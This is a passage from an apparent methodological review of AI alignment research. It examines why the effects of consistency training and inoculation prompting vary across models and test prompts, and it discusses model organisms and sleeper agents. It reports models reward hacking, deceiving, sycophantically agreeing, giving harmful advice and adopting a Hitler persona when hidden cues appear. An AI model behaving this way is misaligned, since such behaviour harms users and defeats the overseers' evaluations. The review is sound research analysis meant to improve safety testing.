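Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. The effect doesn't require 200 billion weights, since none of these models has more than about 70 billion. But the two extreme results are doubtful. Ministral also became less capable and less coherent, which may have raised its score. Because of Qwen's unusual architecture, fine-tuning changed only part of what it changed in the other models, so Qwen may have received a weaker treatment. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed per combination, so their narrow error margins don't include variation between runs.

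They then compared this detailed measure with the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. The two agreed fairly well on how much a model had changed overall (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the single rate often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce. In most of these pairs, both models probably scored zero. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, for instance, averaged 0.00 on the original questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Such pairs differed most often on deception, so finding no "broad misalignment" on the eight questions is weak evidence that fine-tuning hasn't made a model more deceptive.

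### Consistency training

Emergent misalignment varies between models mainly in the size of the effect. The effect of some remedies may even reverse direction from one model to another. Consistency training methods train a model to respond in the same way to related prompts, or to give consistent answers across several attempts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it on models that answer correctly when asked neutrally but agree with the user when the user states a wrong opinion.

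Each training example pairs a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, with a wrapped prompt, in which the user also says they prefer a wrong answer. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), researchers fine-tune the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the network's internal activity on the wrapped prompt to match its activity on the clean one. Neither method needs anyone to write correct answers, but both assume the model already behaves well on clean prompts.

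Irpan and colleagues tested both methods against direct preference optimization (DPO) on five Google models. DPO trained each model to prefer the answer it gave to the clean prompt over the answer it gave to the wrapped one. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Starting model | Before | After BCT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
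| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |

BCT reduced sycophancy in every model, by between 3.2 and 12.8 percentage points. Gemini had much less sycophancy to remove, and the reductions were more similar as a share of each model's sycophantic answers, ranging from 23% to 36%. Whether an effect counts as heterogeneous can therefore depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion.

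DPO raised the smallest model's score by 23 points and lowered Gemini's by 13. Because these effects have opposite signs, measuring them on a different scale would not make them agree. The average over the five models is a gain of about 4 points, which would lead a developer to expect a modest improvement in Gemini. But each figure comes from the best run in a search over learning rates, so nobody can tell whether DPO would fail in Gemini again.

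BCT also cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another.

### When the starting model already has the flaw

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied BCT, ACT and five other consistency methods to model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. They started from seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights and gave them one of four flaws: reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in how its work is graded; spurious correlations, where it relies on incidental features, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambience; emergent misalignment; and sycophancy. To produce sycophancy, they used about 20 examples in which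 a user proposes a correct answer to a mathematics problem and the model confirms it, then tested the models on problems where the user's answer was wrong.

The other five methods have the model generate its own training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts. The table shows the results for BCT and ACT, with 20 runs for each flaw and method. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative number means less misbehaviour.

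| Flaw | Change with BCT | Runs improved | Change with ACT | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | 95% | −55.2 | 100% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | 95% | −17.2 | 95% |
| Spurious correlations | −13.2 | 70% | +9.5 | 30% |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | 35% | +18.8 | 10% |

ACT reduced misbehaviour by an average of 11 points across the four flaws. "ACT reduces misalignment" is therefore true of these models if it is read as a claim about the average, but it would badly mislead a developer worried about sycophancy.

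Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues removed training examples on which the model misbehaved even without the added cue. The model organisms were already sycophantic, and Africa and Mani say that even the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, so training for consistency spread the sycophancy. This explanation is plausible but not yet shown. In the paper's own example, the clean prompt is just a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no opinion for the model to agree with. A direct test would apply BCT to the same model organisms in two separate runs, one with all their answers to clean prompts and one with only the correct answers.

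Another comparison suggests that the starting model matters. Africa and Mani applied consistency training to sycophantic versions of Llama 3.1, some built from the base model and some from Meta's assistant version. On average, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the versions built from the base model and fell by 0.2 points in those built from the assistant version. Averaging the two results would give an increase of about 10 points, which describes neither group. They attribute the protection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but assistant training usually has several stages, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

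Africa and Mani's main measure is the share of runs that improved, which is another form of vote counting. They chose it because the effects varied so much, but it can mislead about their size. As a control, they fine-tuned some models on the models' own unselected answers. This reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, but by an average of only 0.8 points, while it reduced reward hacking in fewer runs (70%) but by a much larger average of 7.1 points. The same control left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), whereas having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points, so some of the harm seems to come from how the methods choose or rewrite answers.

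### Estimating the variation between models

A multi-level model estimates the average effect and the variation around it together. In its simplest form,

d_ij = μ + u_j + e_ij

Here d_ij is the difference between the treated and control copies in run i of starting model j. μ is the average effect over starting models, u_j is how far model j's effect is from that average, and e_ij is the remaining variation from seeds and test noise. The main results are μ and the standard deviations of u and e.

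A rough calculation with Schreiber and Goldstein's published differences for the 12 open models gives an average effect of 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.5. The standard deviation is about 1.2 points between starting models and about 0.5 between runs of the same model. Unlimited seeds would therefore reduce the standard error of the average only from 0.35 to 0.33, while doubling the number of models would reduce it to about 0.25.

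The 95% interval for the effect in one pair of runs from a new starting model is much wider, from about −1.9 to +3.4. This calculation assumes that effects are normally distributed across models, which DeepSeek-V3.1's very large effect makes doubtful. It also treats the models as independent, although several come from the same family. A fuller analysis would add a level for model family.

Researchers can also add a suspected effect modifier:

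d_ij = μ + βx_j + u_j + e_ij

If x_j is 1 for assistant models and 0 for base models, β is the average effect in assistant models minus the average effect in base models. Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama models would give a β of −20 points. But it includes only two sizes of Llama, each in a base and an assistant version, so β would be estimated from two pairs of starting models, no matter how many runs they did on each.

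## Changing the test prompts: the case of inoculation prompting

The effect of a training method can depend on the test prompts as well as the starting model. Suppose a method lowers deception from 20% to 2% on ordinary questions but leaves it at 20% whenever a user asks for the answer formatted as computer code. A test with no such requests would show a 90% reduction. Training more models or asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the exception.

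Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025 to stop models from learning bad behaviour from flawed training data. It worked well in the first tests, but by April 2026 researchers had found that the bad behaviour could return when a test prompt resembled the training prompts.

### How the method works

Models often learn something unwanted from training data along with something useful. For example, a set of programming solutions may teach a model to write Python but also to cheat by writing code that passes only the tests it can see. Finding and rewriting the bad examples can take a lot of work. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the answers as they are and add an instruction to the prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that works only on the given test. They then fine-tune the model as usual and leave the instruction out when people use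 the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first demonstrated this with two harmless habits, by rewriting the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 showed both habits in unrelated conversations. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Tested without that sentence, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced a model that wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

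Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the model assign a higher probability to the unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights more when the model gives the training answers a low probability. A model that usually answers in English gives a Spanish answer a low probability, so training pushes it towards Spanish in general. If the prompt already includes an instruction to use Spanish, that push is weaker. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them.

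Two of their experiments support this. In one, they taught Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when called Alice and in Spanish when called Bob. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. In the other, they trained models on insecure code. A prompt that described the errors in the code worked as an inoculation, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them did not. The meaning of the instruction therefore matters, and extra text by itself isn't enough.

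Alternatively, the model may learn the unwanted behaviour but tie it to the training prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who argued that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on features of that prompt, including traits the developers want. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests without the instruction, and both may be partly true. But if the behaviour is tied to the prompt, it should return when a test prompt resembles the training prompt, even if nobody asks for it.

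### The first results

Tan and colleagues tested the method against emergent misalignment, using three training sets that each make a model broadly misaligned. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions in all three cases. The narrow effect remained, since the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The team could not explain why system prompts such as "You write insecure code", which don't ask for malice, could still bring out broad misalignment.

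Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating in code, misleading clues in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and rude replies on Reddit. They generally averaged results over at least five seeds. With two of the four inoculation prompts used in the coding task, the Qwen-2-7B base model solved more problems properly after training than before, even though every training solution was a cheat. This was probably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Models trained with unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, did much worse, as did models trained with unchanged prompts and asked for a general solution only at test time.

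Small changes in wording had large effects. In the sycophancy task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. "Inoculation prompting" therefore covers many treatments, and a result for one prompt may not hold for another. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.90. In the remaining case, Qwen-2-7B base, none of the inoculation prompts produced any cheating before training, so they could not be ranked this way.

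They also found that inoculation had a side effect in two of six models, which became more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Qwen2.5-7B base cheated more when told to cheat, and Llama 3 8B relied more on the misleading clue when told to use it. They tested four models on the separate question of whether inoculation made them more willing to help with harmful requests in general. Only Qwen2.5-7B base became more compliant, while two others became slightly less so and the fourth did not change significantly.

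All these results came from supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production environments had learned reward hacking and become more broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90% and that Anthropic started using the method to train Claude. These results are better evidence about commercial training than the fine-tuning experiments, but the tests did not include the inoculation prompt.

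### Mixing in harmless data

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only confine it to certain prompts, a pattern they call conditional misalignment. Besides inoculation, they studied two simpler remedies, including dilution, in which developers mix the bad examples with harmless ones.

They mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture, using at least three seeds. Each model answered the eight original questions about emergent misalignment 100 times, first without a system prompt and then with one that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. That format resembles the insecure code in the training data but has nothing to do with malice. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

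| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | No system prompt | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Diluting the insecure code with harmless examples appears to remove almost all the misalignment when models are tested without the system prompt, even if only one training example in ten is harmless. But when the prompt is included, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduces misalignment in GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

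The averages don't show how results differ between questions. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code. They trained six models at each of three key proportions, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise. A developer therefore can't assume that less bad data means less misalignment on every question.

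The subject of a question can be a cue too. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question included "in the maritime industry". None of its answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, compared with 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's. A developer who didn't know about the poisoned recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

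### Fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards

Developers can also fine-tune on harmless data after the bad data instead of mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero without a system prompt and 0.41% with the Python format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that format.

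The remaining misalignment is real but very small. The 0.41% rate is about ten answers out of 2,400, since each of the eight questions was answered 100 times for each of three seeds. In the model examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

Later fine-tuning left far less misalignment than dilution did. Mixing all 6,000 insecure code examples with 10,000 harmless ones would give a dataset with 37.5% insecure code. GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the Python format rose steadily between the 20% and 90% mixtures, which suggests a rate of 22% to 25% at 37.5%, more than fifty times the 0.41% measured after later fine-tuning. The two experiments differed in the order of the data, but also in the training settings used in the first stage of the later fine-tuning. Still, a gap this large suggests that the order of the examples may matter as much as their number,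 so "add harmless data" is too vague to describe a training intervention.

Later training does not always leave as little misalignment as it did in GPT-4o. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking models further safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked through a task as an agent. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, because MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had learned the bad behaviour through reinforcement learning rather than from fixed examples.

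### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

To test inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misaligned answers under the same prompt after training prove little, because the model has been told to be malicious. The copies also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant", which is more informative. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

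The comparison shows that the inoculated models are unsafe under some ordinary prompts, but not that inoculation made them worse. Showing that would require a control model trained on the same insecure code without inoculation and tested with the same harmless prompts. Inoculation might have lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour under those prompts too, but by less than it did without a system prompt.

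The persona experiment had this kind of control. The researchers mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in the same unusual format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten new copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

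Without a system prompt, inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of the ten copies. Four of the ten never gave Hitler as their name, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The team left the failed copy out of its further tests, so those results apply only to runs where inoculation worked. One failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%, using the same kind of 95% bound as for runs without failures.

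When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the nine copies gave Hitler as their name almost every time. The prompt asks only for an unexpected character, so the models must have learned to connect it with Hitler in particular. The rate was far above the 31% for models trained without inoculation, so with this prompt, inoculation made the behaviour worse.

Other prompts also triggered the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some copies and 90% in others, although only the seed differed between them. Two developers who each tested a different copy could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many answers. The controls without inoculation showed no consistent pattern across these prompts.

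The result also depended on the measure and the prompt's wording. Misaligned answers to the eight general questions changed much less than the name did, falling from 11% without inoculation to 6% with it, and rising to 13% when the inoculation prompt was present. When the team inoculated with a different prompt that mentioned a well-known twentieth-century person, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only when a prompt used very similar wording. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as evidence of a typical rate.

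They also returned to Betley and colleagues' insecure code with an educational framing, which Tan and colleagues regard as a form of inoculation. In seven copies of GPT-4.1 trained on this material, misalignment was near zero on the standard questions but averaged 7.1% when the prompt said the answer was for a class. With the same cue, the rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%. A cue that elicits misalignment in one model may therefore elicit almost none in another.

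### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained the model off-policy, meaning it learned from answers it had not written. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. If inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising, it should work better on-policy, because a model that follows the inoculation prompt already produces answers like those it is trained on.

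To test this, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions but to be truthful about everything else. They collected its wrong answers and fine-tuned it on them with the same instruction in place. To leave the model something to learn, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with the letter "a". They trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on Qwen3-32B's wrong answers to the same questions.

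With the training instruction present, 11.6% of the on-policy copy's answers to the general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% of the other copy's. The instruction called for truthful answers to these questions because they were not trivia. With a harmless variation of the instruction, or one that called for right answers, the on-policy copy showed no misalignment. On-policy training therefore reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment but did not eliminate it.

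In a similar experiment with a longer instruction, training each model on its own answers substantially reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. In further tests on these two models, conditional misalignment was higher when the training answers were less probable under the model, which fits the idea that surprise matters. But one of the three models did not benefit from on-policy training, so "on-policy training prevents conditional misalignment" would be a poor general claim.

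The models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments also reasoned in writing before they answered. To see whether this helps, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning. With the training instruction present, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned if the training data included the reasoning, and 6.3% if it was left out. An earlier version, trained on answers that Qwen had written without reasoning, had a rate of 18.4%. The fall from 6.3% to 3.1% is the better estimate of the reasoning text's effect, because the answers in the training data were the same. Much of the larger fall, from 18.4% to 3.1%, must come from other differences between the datasets.

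These findings may help explain why inoculation worked so well in production training. MacDiarmid and colleagues used on-policy training with reasoning, and reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. When they instead fine-tuned on finished attempts rewritten to include an inoculation prompt, misalignment remained, especially in tests of agents. But Dubiński and colleagues only imitated parts of reinforcement learning, and they leave a full test of conditional misalignment under reinforcement learning to future work.

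### How much the remaining behaviour matters

Dubiński and colleagues do not recommend giving up these remedies. The remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts, and they can lower the rate on prompts with cues too. Whether a remedy does more good than harm overall depends on how often people use each kind of prompt:

overall effect = Σ q(c) × τ(c)

Here c is a kind of prompt, q(c) is its share of all conversations, and τ(c) is the treatment effect on prompts of that kind. Like Dupré's average over a population, this average changes whenever the mix of prompts changes.

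Suppose that in the persona experiment, the inoculated model gives Hitler as its name in every conversation that contains the inoculation prompt and in no others, while the model without inoculation does so in 31% of conversations, with or without the prompt. Inoculation then lowers the overall rate as long as fewer than 31% of conversations contain the prompt. In practice that share would normally be tiny, so inoculation would clearly improve the average, but anyone who knew the prompt could bring out the persona at will.

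Rare cues can also matter in a widely used product. If one conversation in a thousand resembled the Python format and 22.3% of the answers in those conversations were misaligned, the overall rate would be about 0.02%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no misaligned answers. But ten million conversations a day would contain about 2,200. The true number would probably be much smaller, because the eight test questions are unusually likely to bring out misalignment.

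A developer who has the training data can look for such cues by adding the formats, topics and system prompts found in it to ordinary test questions. She should put the same questions to the starting model, since a strange format might cause bad answers by itself, and to a model trained without the remedy, to see whether the remedy helps when that cue is present. This is much harder if she doesn't know which examples are bad, because the list of possible cues is then very long, and the persona experiment suggests that she wouldn't think of some of the cues that matter.

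### Two proposed repairs

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues proposed replacing the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again. They first train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Since the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training pushes the second one less towards learning it. After training, they remove the frozen adapter. The method uses no special prompt that a later prompt could resemble.

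Riché and colleagues compared this method with inoculation prompting and other methods in nine experiments on five families of models. In three of the experiments, inoculation prompting had created unexpected triggers. The basic adapter method created no new triggers in these three, even with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt or shared its keywords. Picking cases where inoculation prompting fails makes the adapter method look better, but two additional experiments led to similar conclusions. An automated search for harmful prompts, with 20 ten-turn conversations for each model, also found no new triggers. They call this weak evidence.

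Models learned less of the wanted behaviour with the adapter method than with inoculation prompting. Two variants that regulate the adapter during training preserved more of that behaviour, but some triggers again elicited the unwanted behaviour. The confidence intervals for the averages over the nine experiments are wide, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain. As a control, a random adapter of the same magnitude worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which strengthens the case that the adapter's content matters.

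*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a different repair. Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted behaviour, so the paper's method, stratified inoculation prompting, uses a small set of clean examples to show it. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean. The team repeated these until they made up 25% of the training run, and paired them with varied prompts that did not request the unwanted behaviour. Some of these prompts were neutral, some were irrelevant, and some explicitly rejected the inoculation prompt. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

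In three of the six experiments, the training data contained harmful advice, and the researchers measured emergent misalignment with 48 general questions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under a standard "helpful assistant" prompt, averaged over three seeds.

| Harmful advice in training | Before fine-tuning | No inoculation | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
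| Financial | 3.3 | 76.0 | 28.5 | 12.6 |
| Extreme sports | 7.1 | 33.9 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| Medical | 4.0 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 10.6 |

Ordinary inoculation cut the rate by at least half in each case, and stratified inoculation cut it much further. The financial figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers counted only coherent answers. With stratified inoculation, only 36% of the answers to the general questions were coherent, compared with 90% in the medical experiment.

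Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured how strongly the trained behaviour itself appeared under six kinds of prompt that did not ask for it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average over six experiments was about 53 with ordinary inoculation and 22 with the stratified method, compared with 16 for models trained only on clean examples. The score for dangerous medical advice was 72.9 with ordinary inoculation and 29.7 with the stratified method.

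Part of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples. When the team repeated them just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified method. Varying the prompts therefore also helped. The stratified method usually preserved the wanted behaviour better, except in the financial experiment, where the use of technical terms fell by 7.8 points.

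This repair works only if developers can reliably identify some clean examples. Putting bad answers among the supposedly clean ones substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, but leaving some clean answers among the bad ones did little harm. The method also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on request. A model inoculated against capital letters still averaged 90.6 out of 100 for capitals when the inoculation prompt told it to use them. Each of the six experiments had one wanted and one unwanted behaviour, both known in advance, and neither repair has yet been tested in production reinforcement learning.

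### The claim that remains

When GPT-4.1 is fine-tuned on insecure code that it did not write, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts lowers the rate of misaligned answers to general questions asked without a system prompt, compared with the same training without the addition. The evidence on inoculation prompting supports this claim, which specifies the behaviour, the test prompts, the training setting and the control. The claim does not extend to writing insecure code, which the inoculated models still do, or to prompts that resemble the training data. It is therefore too broad to say that inoculation prompting stops models from learning bad behaviour.

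In a separate result on production reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced broad misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in tests without the inoculation prompt. Companies care more about this setting, but the evidence on cues comes almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who relies on the production result still needs to know how her model behaves when a user's prompt resembles the inoculation prompt.

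## Extending results to untested models: stand-ins and mechanisms

Researchers study inoculation mostly in supervised fine-tuning because few of them can repeat a company's reinforcement learning. Even the companies may only be able to train their largest models once. Researchers therefore experiment on a stand-in and extend the result to the target, the model they want to know about.

### Smaller models, cheaper treatments and cheaper measures

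König and colleagues call stand-ins proxies and sort them by what they replace. A proxy model is trained with a scaled-down version of the target model's recipe. It usually has fewer weights, but researchers can instead keep the size the same and use less training text. A proxy treatment is a version of the intervention that takes fewer resources, such as fine-tuning a finished model on honest text instead of including that text in pretraining. A proxy outcome is a measurement that takes fewer resources, such as asking 100 of a benchmark's questions instead of all 10,000.

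On their account, a stand-in is valid if it gives the same treatment effect as the original. With ψ for the recipe, a for the intervention, y for the outcome and a prime for whatever researchers have replaced, the conditions are

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′) for a proxy model,

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ) for a proxy treatment, and

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ) for a proxy outcome.

A small model can stand in for a target model that behaves differently, as long as the method has the same effect on both. If a method lowers deception from 40% to 32% in the small model and from 20% to 12% in the target, the effect is −8 percentage points in both, so the small model is a valid stand-in. But it isn't valid for a developer who measures the effect as a proportional reduction, because the method removes a fifth of the deception in the small model and two-fifths in the target.

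Researchers can also extrapolate to an untested model when a method's effect varies with model size, as long as it varies predictably. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models get larger, and developers extrapolate the trend. Suppose a method lowers deception by 2 points in a model with one billion weights, 4 points at 10 billion and 6 points at 100 billion. Continuing the trend gives 8 points at one trillion, but only an experiment at a larger scale can show whether the trend continues.

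Extrapolation has worked best for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text and changes smoothly with size. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-weight model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. That team was predicting the outcome of one training recipe. To predict a treatment effect, researchers must accurately estimate the difference between two recipes, which may be small compared with the error in either forecast.

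The same literature contains many failed extrapolations. Several teams found that their scaling laws held only as long as the mix of pretraining data stayed the same. Conclusions from small models about which data is best can also be wrong once other training settings change. If a behaviour appears only above a certain model size, smaller models can't be used to study it. If Schreiber and Goldstein had tested only open models with fewer than 200 billion weights, they would have found no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code.

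Researchers who use a proxy treatment or outcome can study the target model itself, but they risk measuring the wrong thing. For example, using fine-tuning as a proxy for pretraining exaggerates privacy leaks, partly because a model has usually forgotten text that it saw once, early in pretraining. A developer who trusts such a study may give up some of the model's quality for privacy protection it doesn't need. Proxy outcomes can also mislead, since methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a few questions fail for the best models. A developer who relies on these methods could overlook her best model.

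Researchers may use several stand-ins in one study, for example by fine-tuning a two-billion-weight model and asking it 100 questions to learn about pretraining a commercial model. The result carries over only if the errors from all the stand-ins are small or cancel out.

### Implanted flaws

To test a remedy for deception, researchers need a model that deceives, and they need to know when it does. They often train such a model, known as a model organism. Because they implanted the flaw, they can check whether an audit finds it or a remedy removes it, and they can compare the organism with the starting model, which doesn't have it.

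If a remedy removes a flaw that researchers deliberately trained into a model, it works on at least one flaw of that kind. A failure can be more informative, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the behaviour persisted through safety training. Their result refutes the claim that safety training always removes deception. But neither a success nor a failure shows how often ordinary training produces such flaws, so neither gives an average effect for the models that companies release.

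An implanted flaw may also be easier or harder to remove than a natural one. Researchers typically implant a flaw by briefly fine-tuning the model on a narrow set of examples after it has learned everything else. A flaw from ordinary training could develop over a long period of reinforcement learning, together with skills the developer wants to keep.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers usually check only whether a model organism has the flaw. They propose judging organisms on three objectives. The flaw should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise, the model should keep its general abilities, and its written reasoning and internal activity should look natural. To measure how natural the reasoning looks, they ask a language model to distinguish the organism's reasoning from the starting model's. The organism gets the highest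 score if the language model does no better than chance.

Many existing model organisms do badly on this test. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. These models scored 86% as high as the starting model on conversation quality and only 47% as high on the naturalness of their reasoning. The original team had used supervised fine-tuning, and both scores improved significantly when Wang and colleagues implanted the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead.

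They then implanted three medical biases in Llama-3.1-8B, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. For all three, DPO preserved more of the model's medical knowledge than supervised fine-tuning. Earlier work had recommended mixing in ordinary chat data to make the flaw less obvious in the model's internal activity. Here, the chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up its style, including its bullet points.

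The best results came from averaging the organism's weights with those of the starting model:

W = (1 − q) × W(start) + q × W(organism)

Setting q = 1 gives the original organism, and q = 0 gives the starting model. In one organism with an age bias, the bias was about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the required level at q = 0.6 and lower. Medical accuracy and naturalness recovered as q fell, so a developer can undo some of the training's damage without losing the flaw.

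Flaws aren't consistently easier or harder to find in organisms that perform better. Wang and colleagues examined 163 organisms with tools that read a model's internal activity. For the race bias, the tools found more signs of the bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, they found fewer in organisms with better conversation quality (−0.40). The organisms differ in many ways, so these correlations don't show that better accuracy or conversation quality caused the difference. The study evaluates organisms as tests for auditing tools, and it doesn't establish whether a remedy that works on a realistic organism is more likely to work on a natural flaw. Wang and colleagues measure realism by how closely an organism resembles its starting model, but a model whose flaw developed alongside its abilities may not resemble any model without the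 flaw.

### Which lessons carried over

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy took three lessons about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from one area of research and tested whether each held in another.

At Anthropic, training a model on the reasons for a behaviour had made the behaviour generalize better than training on examples alone. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with a trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on boxed answers to mathematics questions, and it then boxed 10% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 95%, averaged over three seeds.

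So the lesson carried over, but the explanation only partly did. A sentence that said the question was one of a larger set, and didn't mention boxes, raised the rate to 63%. Other irrelevant sentences also helped, though less, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Without these controls, they could easily have credited the whole improvement to the reason.

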